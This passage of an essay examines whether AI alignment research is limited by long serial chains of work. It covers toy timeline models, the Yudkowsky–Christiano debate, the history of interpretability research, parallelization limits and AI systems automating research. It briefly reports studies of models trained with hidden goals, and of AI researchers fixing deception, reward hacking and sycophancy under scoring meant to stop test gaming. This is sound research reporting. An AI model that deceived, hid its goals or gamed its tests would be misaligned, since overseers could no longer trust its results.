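Suppose instead that the chain is equally likely to take any time between 5 and 45 years, which keeps the average at 25. The probability that it fits a 26-year window is (26 − 5) ÷ 40, or 52.5%, and the probability that it fits a 24-year window is 47.5%. In this case, losing two years lowers the probability by five percentage points, and losing a week lowers it by about a twentieth of a point.

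If success requires both the chain and the parallel work, and the chances of finishing each are independent, losing two years is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finishing the parallel work enough to offset the lower chance of finishing the chain. The table gives the break-even rise as a proportion of the parallel work's original chance.

| Window before and after | Chance that the chain fits | Rise needed in the chance of finishing the parallel work |
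|---|---|---|
| 26 to 24 years | 52.5% to 47.5% | 11% |
| 12 to 10 years | 17.5% to 12.5% | 40% |
| 8 to 6 years | 7.5% to 2.5% | 200% |
| 4 to 2 years | 0% to 0% | None |

With 26 years left, the trade could easily be a good one, since faster progress would only have to raise a 60% chance of the parallel work being ready to a little over 66%. With 12 years left, the time to Ord's median date, a 50% chance would have to rise to 70%, and if the chance were already above about 71%, no improvement could be enough. So Soares's conclusion is strongest when the window is short but still longer than the shortest plausible chain, and when the parallel work would probably be finished anyway. His toy model assumes the second condition by giving that work 21 years to spare.

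The even spread is only one way to express ignorance. A Global Priorities Project essay on problems of unknown difficulty spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a chain is as likely to take 5 to 10 years as 10 to 20. Over the same 5-to-45-year range, shortening the window from 26 years to 24 lowers the chance of finishing by under four percentage points, but shortening it from 12 to 10 lowers it by about eight. The essay also notes that a problem may have a large, predictable part as well as an unknown one. For example, if researchers knew that training a new generation takes 20 years, the likely lengths might cluster just above 20, and losing two years around that point would again greatly reduce the chance of finishing.

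The chance of finishing in time also depends on how many chains there are and whether all of them have to finish. In Soares's model, all four must finish. If each has an independent length between 5 and 45 years, the chance that all four fit into 26 years is about 8%, and losing two years cuts it to 5%.

Several chains can also be alternative routes to the same goal. Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them won't finish in a quarter of the time. Talented newcomers tend to start their own research directions, and he sees no synergy between, for example, the programmes of Paul Christiano and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. But separate directions help if any one of them would be enough. With ten independent routes, each equally likely to take 5 to 45 years, the chance that at least one finishes within 12 years is about 85%, compared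 with 17.5% for a single route. This is too optimistic, since most routes may lead nowhere and those that work may share the same obstacles. Still, unless the window is shorter than the quickest route, extra people can raise the chance of success even if they can't shorten any one chain.

Unfinished work may have some value too. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a version of Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule that applies to progress itself. Under that version, somewhat less work always means somewhat less progress, with no threshold below which all progress is lost. This seems about right for a collection of safety tests, but less so for a proof, where the first nine steps may be useless without the tenth.

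Capabilities research may affect more than the date AGI arrives. One reader of Soares's essay thought that keeping existing systems close to the limit of what engineers know how to build could help, because it might lengthen the time between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. The reader guessed that each doubling of that time could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Another reader asked why such research wouldn't bring both dates forward equally. Neither had measurements, but their exchange shows that counting lost years isn't enough to judge the trade.

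### The objection, premise by premise

Soares's essay was about whether to speed up AI. The more general objection to slow research doesn't depend on that question, and it has five premises:

1. Safe transformative AI requires a certain result, such as a sound theory of how to give an AI system a goal.
2. Reaching that result takes a chain of dependent steps that lasts D years.
3. No amount of extra labour can make the chain shorter than D.
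4. The window is shorter than D.
5. A chain that is unfinished when the window closes does little or no good.

It follows that the result will not arrive in time, and that the effort people put into the chain is mostly wasted.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise is doubtful because imperfect methods might be good enough for the earliest transformative systems. The second is an estimate with a very wide range, and people disagree by decades about the fourth.

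Premise 3 is close to true by definition if extra labour means more people like today's researchers, but it is much less secure if labour includes AI systems that work faster than people. It may also be too absolute. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers automated research under a hard limit, a soft limit and no binding limit on parallel work. Serial depth is a hard limit. Under a soft limit, each extra researcher adds less than the last but always adds something, so a chain has no fixed minimum length.

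Older research is at least partial evidence against premise 5. Soares and his colleagues never solved the shutdown problem, but other researchers took up their description of it within two years. A theory of agency that is half finished in 2038 might produce a useful definition or a warning about a tempting mistake. That would be worth much less than a method for aligning powerful systems, and a funder who pays for the method should not count on it.

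### Start now, or don't start

The same reasoning can support the opposite advice, which is to start right away. People can delay starting a chain by at most the length of the window minus D, which is one year in the toy model. If the model had been literally true in 2022, the window would close in 2048, and four people who began immediately would finish in 2047. Four people who begin in 2026 would finish in 2051, three years too late. A chain that only just fits is therefore more urgent than almost anything else, because, unlike parallel work, it can't catch up after a late start.

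If the chain certainly doesn't fit, nobody should start it. If 12 years are left and the chain must take 25, those four people would do more good working on the five-year pieces, or persuading governments and companies to lengthen the window. If the window is 60 years, the chain can wait for a decade or more, and the people who start it then will have a better idea of which problem to solve.

Choosing among these requires knowing which chain is longest and roughly how long it is, which researchers often learn only by doing some of the work. A plan to put serial work first could easily favour work that looks abstract when the bottleneck is elsewhere, perhaps in a slow series of experiments.

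Soares guessed that agent foundations wouldn't succeed, and his median forecast was shorter than a window of decades. He still wanted many more people to work on it, though not everyone, because he thought it was neglected. He also expected that if things do go well, people will have had more time than his median forecast allowed. If he is right, it is reasonable to put some effort into slow projects even when a short window is more likely.

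It also costs less than it sounds, because the chains in his model occupy only four people at a time, out of the 40 who could finish everything in 25 years. A funder who sees only a modest chance that the chains will finish in time could reasonably pay for those four and put everyone else on work that would be useful sooner. Moving the other 36 onto the chains would not finish them any faster.

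## Is safety research more serial than the research that builds AI?

The long sequence of steps in safety research is a special problem only if building AI takes a shorter sequence. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it does. He compared research on Friendly AI, his name for AI designed to keep good goals as it improves itself, with research on AI that nobody has made safe. He thought Friendly AI research was more mathematical and depended more on insight. He also thought the most likely reason for failing to build Friendly AI was that its theory required too many steps that each built on the last. Extra workers and computing power, he argued, would do more for people who ignored safety, because they could "cobble together lots of pieces" and make more use of raw computing power.

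He concluded from this that economic growth leaves safety researchers less time, because a richer world has more AI researchers and faster computers, so unsafe AI arrives sooner. He said he would rather unsafe AI were due in 2055 than in 2035. If safety needed a 25-year chain of research that started in 2013, the work would finish in 2038, three years too late for the earlier date and 17 years ahead of the later one.

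Yudkowsky grew up believing that economic growth was one of the best things that could happen to people, and he still thought so for any future without this race between safety research and AI development. He asked whether a decent person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow. He wasn't proposing that anyone deliberately slow it.

### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's odds

Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the argument depended on a long list of claims. He didn't see how Yudkowsky could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. He thought the harm from growth would be small even if they were all true.

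Yudkowsky replied that this method can make almost anything look improbable. Someone writing before the moon landings could have listed dozens of things that had to go right, including some that turned out to be unnecessary, and left out every alternative route. He called this the "unpacking fallacy". He then went through Christiano's list and gave his own odds:

- The long-run future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI: between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour.
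- Safety has problems that need a lot of insight and don't divide well, compared with the many ways of assembling an unsafe AI: between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.
- If the first claim is true, growth matters in the long run mainly through its effect on AI research: 10 to 1 or better.

He thought another item on the list was irrelevant and merged two others. Multiplying his probabilities gives between 51% and 66%, whereas five independent claims at 50% each would give about 3%. So the two men disagreed mostly about how likely each claim was and how many the argument needed, and only a little about whether it was fair to multiply them.

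Christiano also made stronger objections than the multiplication. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a million skilled workers who appear this year and leave the next. They would make AI research more parallel only if much of the important research was being done that year, which seemed unlikely in 2013. He also compared safety to understanding a dam before building it. It would be odd to claim that adding engineers makes people less likely to understand the dam, on the grounds that one of them might find a careless way to build it.

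Christiano also argued that growth helps because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents, which people mostly aren't trying to have. Yudkowsky wanted a specific story in which these benefits would arrive soon enough to outweigh the lost time. Christiano answered that better-educated people might, for example, be more likely to delay running a dangerous system, but he thought it was a mistake to rest the case on any one story.

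Yudkowsky identified the claim about insight as the weak point of his argument. He defended it mainly by saying that the opposite claim, that safety work divides more easily than other AI work, was even weaker. That may be a reason to favor his claim, but it isn't evidence of how large the difference is.

### Does growth give researchers more time?

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each of whom would have started out ignorant. On this view, growth in effect gives working people more time. Her examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which leave researchers more hours for research.

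In the example of the 25-year chain, economic growth moves the deadline from 42 years after 2013 to 22 years after. The chain still fits if the same growth shortens it by 12%, a small reduction compared with the rough halving of the wait for AI.

But a richer economy doesn't obviously help people think faster. Suppose a theorist works 50 hours a week and spends 30 of them on her main problem. If growth took every other task off her hands, she could spend all 50 hours on it and finish a five-year step in three years. After that, conveniences like coffee lids and robotic cars would save her no more time. Grace allowed that growth might speed up many things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but she said this wasn't obviously true and would need a separate argument.

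Alignment researchers have since discussed similar ideas for shortening serial work. One suggestion was to help a gifted theorist work as fast as possible by having other people cook for her, mow her lawn and find experts to answer her questions. Another was to look harder for people who think well together. A participant with experience in academia guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive on a new problem.

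If he is roughly right, the size of the field matters a great deal. Among ten researchers, the chance that at least one pair works well together is between 4% and 20%. A hundred researchers form over a hundred times as many pairs, which should include between 5 and 25 good ones. A small field may therefore look more serial than it is, because its members haven't yet met the people they could share the work with.

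### What a year's head start is worth

In 2018, Christiano told Robert Wiblin that he expected the value of early safety research to fade. He said that work putting the field a year ahead of where it would otherwise be might leave it 11 months ahead after five years and eight months ahead after ten. He doubted that his own research would matter much if AI took 50 years to arrive, because other people would have had so long to rediscover it.

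Christiano's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research is strictly serial. If a project consists of steps that must be done in order and that nobody can shorten, a team that starts a year earlier finishes a year earlier, however many people join later. Christiano's head start shrinks because later researchers catch up, which they can do only if extra labour speeds up the work. His figures were offhand guesses, but if they are roughly right, the need to do steps in order is a minor problem for the field.

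He also described safety questions that people with different training could work on at the same time. In one of his proposals, two AI systems would debate a question in front of a human judge. Philosophers could study when debates favour the truth, other researchers could run debates between people, and engineers could build the software. His team was already running experiments alongside the conceptual work.

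Christiano was on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that was testing whether a large group can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small piece of it. If research could be divided like that, even conceptual work would be less serial than it looks. Christiano treated this as an open question, and he thought people had a poor record of bridging very large gaps in expertise.

He didn't think early work was useless. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, introduces a second interview by describing his thought experiment about sending a message to people in 1700. The message could usefully include a list of research questions that people later wished they had taken up sooner. Later researchers can catch up quickly on a question they know about, but work on it may be delayed by decades if nobody has thought to ask it.

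### Mathematics or wartime engineering?

Readers had a similar argument in 2022 about Nate Soares's claim that serial research is the bottleneck in alignment. One pointed out that all his examples came from mathematics and theoretical science, which are unusually serial. Engineering work is much easier to divide among many people, as countries discover when they put more people and money into it during a war.

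A defender of Soares replied that the choice of examples was deliberate. Engineers can work in parallel once they know what they are building, but nobody yet knew even in principle how to align a powerful AI. If someone found the right framework, a huge number of engineers could then help implement it.

The Manhattan Project gives some support to both. Its managers didn't know which method of enriching uranium would work, so they built plants for several at once and eventually fed the product of one into the next. In July 1944, Los Alamos had to abandon its design for a plutonium bomb, because plutonium made in reactors would have set off the chain reaction too early. The laboratory reorganised around a much harder design, divided the work among many groups, and tested a bomb a year later. Before 1944, few people would have predicted that such a hard problem could be solved in a year.

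But physicists had discovered fission in 1938 and worked out the basic theory before the Manhattan Project began, and the project's engineers had a clear test of success. Alignment researchers mostly lack both the theory and the test, though the extent varies by problem. They know fairly well what success looks like when stopping a coding model from cheating on its tests, but not when giving a system far beyond human ability a goal that it will keep.

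Another reader added that researchers may have to do some parallel work first to find out which steps are serial. Los Alamos, for example, had to measure samples of reactor-made plutonium to learn that it needed the harder bomb.

### Measurements from other fields

Nobody has measured the serial depth of alignment research, and historians of science haven't measured it directly for other fields either. Three studies measure something close to it.

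Soares suspected that some fields have to wait for a new generation, and quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived.

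After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8 to 9% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Within about five years, this extra work made up for the collaborators' lost output. Outsiders were slower to enter the field when the scientist's allies still had influence over journals and grants.

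Leading scientists do seem to delay some new ideas. But an increase of 8 or 9%, with newcomers arriving within a few years, doesn't suggest that a field can't progress until a generation has gone. The delay was also partly social, so funders could shorten it by supporting people outside the leading groups. The study can't rule out rarer cases, like the one Soares worried about, in which everyone in a field shares the same mistaken concepts. It also covers only the life sciences, where experiments can expose a bad idea sooner than in a purely theoretical subject.

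In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) measured how far scientific papers are from practical inventions. They used citations to link 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. A paper is one step away if a patent cites it directly. It is two steps away if no patent cites it but a one-step paper does, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a patent, usually in two to four steps. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics was among the furthest.

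This fits the idea that mathematical safety research has further to go before anyone can use it. However, Ahmadpoor and Jones measured the shortest path from a paper to a patent, not the longest necessary chain. An inventor who cites one recent paper may also depend on a century of older work that the shortest path misses, and she may cite papers she didn't need. The number of steps is also a poor measure of time, since three steps could take three years or thirty.

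AI Impacts studied how long mathematical conjectures stay open by collecting conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recording when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and updating the list in 2020. The times to resolution roughly followed a curve with a half-life of about a century, which gives a conjecture an 8% chance of being resolved within 12 years and a 16% chance within 25.

Those chances are probably underestimates, because a conjecture that someone proves in a month rarely becomes famous enough for a list. Taken at face value, they look discouraging for anyone whose safety plan needs a major theorem.

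The shape of AI Impacts' curve is more informative than its length. Suppose a proof takes 100 years on average. If it needs a single discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance of finishing within 25 years is 22%. If it needs five such discoveries in order, each taking 20 years on average, the chance is less than 1%, because researchers would have to be lucky five times in a row. AI Impacts' curve looks like the first case, with a fair number of early successes.

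If many conjectures each need only one lucky idea, more mathematicians should find those ideas sooner, and solving the conjectures isn't very serial. But a list that mixes easy and hard conjectures could produce much the same curve even if the hard ones all needed long chains of steps, each building on the last. AI Impacts' figures don't distinguish between these explanations or show how many people were working on each problem.

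### Interpretability, step by step

Interpretability is a better case for studying chains in AI safety, because its main steps are recent and have clear dates.

Researchers had long noticed that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, explained how this could happen in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022). They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were often active together, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network could store five in two dimensions by pointing them towards the corners of a pentagon. In this arrangement, called superposition, neighbouring features overlap by about 31% (the cosine of 72 degrees), but the overlap does little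 harm if they seldom occur at the same time.

If real models store features like this, researchers need a way to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder does so by translating a model's internal activity, a list of numbers *x*, into a much longer list *f* in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then using *f* to reconstruct *x*. Training minimises

(error in reconstructing *x*)² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*)

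where the entries of *f* can't be negative. The first term keeps the translation accurate. The second charges for every active entry, so each one tends to stand for something specific, and λ sets how high the charge is. In autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic published results within weeks of each other that showed this working on small language models. The Anthropic team broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could recognise.

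By May 2024, Anthropic had done the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

In March 2025, Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing, a method for following how features affect one another as a model produces an answer. Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

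These steps took two and a half years from the first to the last. The table gives a judgement on which steps had to wait for earlier ones.

| Date | Step | What it needed first | Could it have come sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Explaining superposition in tiny networks | Little beyond the right question | Yes, since the experiments were cheap |
| Autumn 2023 | Sparse autoencoders on small language models | Language models and an older method called sparse coding | Yes, by a year or two |
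| May 2024 | Sparse autoencoders on a commercial model | Enough success on small models to justify the cost | Perhaps by some months |
| March 2025 | Circuit tracing | A way to find sparse features in large models | Probably not by much |

Sparse autoencoders mostly didn't depend on the earlier work on superposition. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues had already applied it to a transformer in *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*. The superposition work mattered in practice because it gave researchers a reason to expect the method to succeed, and so to spend money on it. But a well-funded group could have tried the method earlier without the theory. Circuit tracing did depend on earlier work, because researchers have to find features before they can trace the connections between them.

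Some delays in safety research came from outside the field. A reader commenting on Soares's essay noted that large image networks are easier to interpret than small ones trained to read handwritten digits, whose internal filters look like noise. If so, part of interpretability had to wait for better AI. This complicates any comparison between the two kinds of research, because slowing AI development would also have slowed this safety work.

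### A change of direction in 2025

The chain so far may not lead where its researchers hoped. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30% of the features matched. If the features were simply the model's own units of thought, far more of them should have matched.

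In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and by the end of the year it had moved towards problems where it could measure practical progress. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had described linear probes in 2016, so researchers had a better tool for this task six years before the work on superposition began.

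Other evidence is more favourable. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with help from sparse autoencoders. Anthropic also kept working on circuits. The disagreement is partly about aims. A company that wants to detect dangerous requests can use a probe today, but a probe only detects what someone has trained it to detect. Researchers who want to discover goals that nobody suspected need something closer to a full account of the model. The series of research steps leading to that account is unfinished, and its length is unknown.

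Some researchers have taken a different route and used language models to explain internal activity in ordinary words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. By 2026, researchers were also studying verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. LatentQA depended much more on capable language models than on sparse autoencoders. A route like this could make several earlier steps unnecessary, and someone estimating the field's serial depth in 2023 by counting the remaining steps would have had no reason to include it.

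In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei expected that within five to ten years researchers would be able to examine a model reliably, much as a brain scan examines a patient. He feared that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had taken two and a half years to get from toy networks to partial explanations of single answers, so even five years was optimistic unless progress sped up. Interpretability is mostly experimental and well funded, which suggests that the worry about serial depth isn't confined to mathematicians.

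### How long is the builders' chain?

Yudkowsky's view of the people building AI has proved fairly accurate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but growth in computing power contributed even more to progress. Companies could therefore make large gains between major insights by buying more chips.

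Still, the builders had to take some steps in order. In 2014, researchers gave translation networks attention, a mechanism for looking back at the most relevant words. In 2017, others built the transformer almost entirely from attention. Large language models came next, and in 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model. This training works only if the model already gets some answers right. Getting from attention to reasoning models took ten years, four times as long as the interpretability sequence. However, these steps were much bigger, and a different starting point would change the comparison.

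Funding also affects which field looks more serial. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued in 2013 that research on computer chips was more likely than safety research to be held up by steps that can't be rushed. The chip industry had so much funding that it was probably already doing in parallel whatever work could be done that way. Safety research had very little funding, so new researchers could still find many separate problems to work on. Safety research is a much larger field now, but the reasoning still applies wherever good projects lack staff.

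The race between safety research and AI development depends on how much serial work each has left, regardless of how much each has already done. A reader of Soares's essay asked whether he had a similar model for building AI without regard to safety, and guessed that Soares would say few serial years remained. If builders only need to scale up their current systems, a safety theory that needs even ten more years is at a serious disadvantage. If they still need several deep insights, both sides will have to wait for ideas.

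Yudkowsky was probably right that theoretical safety work, such as agent foundations, is more serial than the research that builds AI, since builders can make progress with chips and experiments while theorists still lack the concepts they need. The case is much weaker for safety research on existing models, which uses the same engineers, computers and trial-and-error methods as the work that makes models more capable. Learning from human preferences, for example, went from simulated robots to commercial chatbots in about five years. If training methods, tests and monitoring will be enough, there is little reason to expect safety research to fall behind because its steps are too slow, though it could still fall behind because companies assign too few people to it.

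## Can AI researchers shorten the chain?

If AI systems take over much of the research, people may not have to finish a long chain themselves. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that, for that reason, it still makes sense for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years to work on theory that people would need decades to complete.

Once AI systems can do alignment research, someone will have to decide what they work on, and people can only assign a research direction that they understand well enough to describe. Each year of human work on agent foundations makes that direction clearer and its value easier to judge. Without this work, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement. Nesov therefore thought that even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda is useful, because people can put it in a prompt. He thought this mattered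 most for agent foundations and decision theory (the study of what it means to choose rationally). Interpretability and AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it is misaligned) may be useful soon anyway.

His argument requires only a period, perhaps a short one, in which AI systems can do good research and people still direct them. It would apply even if transformative AI were certain to arrive soon.

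### Who will direct the AI?

Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that the plan fails unless AI researchers take up the agenda. The people who run an AI company must either choose it or defer to AI systems that choose it. An agenda that company leaders don't respect will probably get no AI labour, and the human work on it will have been wasted. He advised researchers to make their agendas credible and to get the credentials and contacts that would let a company hire them to supervise large numbers of AI agents. He also advised them to postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy, though he noted that finished engineering may be what makes an agenda credible.

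The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought this overstated the importance of company leaders. He argued that no company kept a long lead and that companies soon sold their best models to the public, so anyone who learned to use a model well could apply it to their own research agenda. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies owned most of the computing power and would keep more of it for their own projects once AI could do research. Wentworth answered that several companies had plenty, that it would be enough for one of them to sell access, and that alignment research might not need much computing power.

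Thane Ruthenis could imagine companies no longer selling their best models, for example because the models are too useful for cyberattacks, or selling them only to large, vetted customers. If progress sped up, a public model 90 days behind the companies' internal ones might also be far less capable.

Recent events partly support Ruthenis. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Outsiders can still use very capable models, as Wentworth expected, but not always the best one for AI research. An agenda with no supporters inside a leading company is probably at a greater disadvantage than he thought.

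Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from testing present models and from policy work, and a wrong theory may mislead the AI researchers. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it gives them a reason to continue their work.

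Charbel-Raphaël gave no calculation, but a figure like his is easy to reach. If there is a 40% chance that someone directs AI labour to the agenda, a 50% chance that the AI then does the work well and honestly, and a 50% chance that the human notes improve the result, the notes matter 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky's warning about multiplying conditions applies to them. Still, Nesov's title is the claim that short timelines don't devalue long research, while his argument supports only the weaker claim that they leave it with some value.

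### More copies and faster thinking

A company can run many copies of an AI researcher, and each copy may think faster than a person. Extra copies reduce W ÷ N, the total work divided by the number of workers, but they don't reduce the chain's serial depth, D. Faster thinking shortens only the part of D that consists of thinking.

The table shows how long a hypothetical chain would take under different assumptions. The chain takes people 25 years, of which 60% is thinking, 25% is waiting for experiments, and 15% is people checking results before anyone relies on them.

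| Who does the research | Thinking | Experiments | Human checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 years | 6.25 years | 3.75 years | 25 years |
| A million AI copies at human speed | 15 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 25 |
| AI that thinks ten times as fast | 1.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 11.5 |
| AI that thinks infinitely fast | 0 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 |
| AI that thinks ten times as fast, with experiments at twice the speed | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.75 | 8.4 |
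| AI that thinks ten times as fast, but whose work takes twice as long to check | 1.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 15.25 |

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to research in the same way. Here, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole chain about 2.2 times as fast, and even unlimited thinking speed could not make it more than 2.5 times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones similarly treats AI's effect on a field as dependent on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

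If fast AI researchers cut the chain from 25 years to 11.5, it would fit within the 12 years left until Ord's median date, but only if they started almost at once. In each year that people work alone, they complete what the AI researchers would complete in about five and a half months. If the mix of thinking, experiments and checking stays the same throughout, the AI researchers have to start within about 11 months for the chain to finish in time.

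By the same rough arithmetic, if AI researchers arrive in six years and people work on the chain until then, the AI will finish 2.8 years sooner than if it had started from nothing. Six years of pure thinking would save it only about seven months, while slow experiments would save it the full six years if people could run them before the theory was ready. One of Nesov's readers made this point about research on ageing, where much of the work is collecting data on very slow processes. The more data people collect now, the easier it will be for AI to continue.

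This is a problem for Nesov, who wanted people to put theory first. He could fairly reply that theory is useful for choosing a direction as well as for saving time. If six years of theory showed that a direction was a dead end, the AI researchers would not have to spend 11.5 years on it.

Extra copies can shorten a chain by starting on a step before the previous one is finished. If a step has four possible results, four teams can each assume a different one and begin the next step. But covering every combination of results over ten such steps would take about a million teams. This approach also requires people to list the possible results beforehand, which a theorist looking for the right concept of agency can't do.

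AI researchers might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at this kind of judgement, called taste, and then puts its measurements into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, better taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with one forecaster's assumptions and in 88% with *TasteVal*'s estimate of how quickly taste improves. *TasteVal* describes these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They concern the choice of experiments in AI research, so they give little evidence about whether an AI can tell a good definition of agency from a bad one.

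### How many researchers can a field use at once?

There may also be a limit to how many copies are useful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a standard argument that progress could become very fast once AI automates AI research. Better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI, and this loop could overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Models of this kind usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are.

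In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. He imagines engineers trying to make robots more cheaply at a factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

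Trammell therefore adds something he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people divide research, coordinate it and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at the same time. So does software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model,

effective research = the smaller of (research labour available) and (research labour that current tools can use)

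If AI gave a field 1,000 times as much labour but its tools could absorb only 50 times as much, the field would progress as if it had 50 times as much. What happens in the long run depends on how fast those tools improve:

1. If they keep up with the growth in research labour, the limit never matters and the standard argument holds.
2. If they improve more slowly than research labour grows, but faster than the technology that the research is improving, progress still explodes, only more slowly.
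3. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't go on accelerating.

Nobody has measured which case fits AI research. Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AI takes over from people, because new copies start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and records. But the copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

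Even with more computing power, researchers need the results of earlier trials to choose well what to try next. They can't test every possibility. A large model has perhaps 10 trillion adjustable numbers, and even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Each training run also contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Faster chips can shorten these calculations, but adding more chips can't.

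Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The problem could be to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools. His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another, in which case people could have found them all at once, or only in combination, in which case people probably had to find them in order.

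These measurements would be useful, but they would mostly cover research that is easy to divide. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the possibility that a growing population of AI researchers would take the most divisible tasks first, so each further task would be harder to divide than the last. If so, a good result on NanoGPT would overstate how many agents could usefully work on a theory of agency.

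Any limit on how much research can be done in parallel also applies to AI developers. If it slows them down, safety researchers have more time. But if conceptual safety work is harder to divide than engineering, running many copies of an AI will help developers more than safety researchers, much as Yudkowsky feared economic growth would.

### What AI researchers did in 2026

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, got a score and tried again.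 They posted their results to a shared forum.

Each fault had three to five tests. A method's score for a fault was the geometric mean, across those tests, of the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. With two tests, a method that closed 64% of one gap and 4% of the other would score 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%. This stopped the AI researchers from scoring well by improving the result on one test and neglecting the rest.

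For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to each spend up to eight hours on a method. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had tried. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the AI, because people could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

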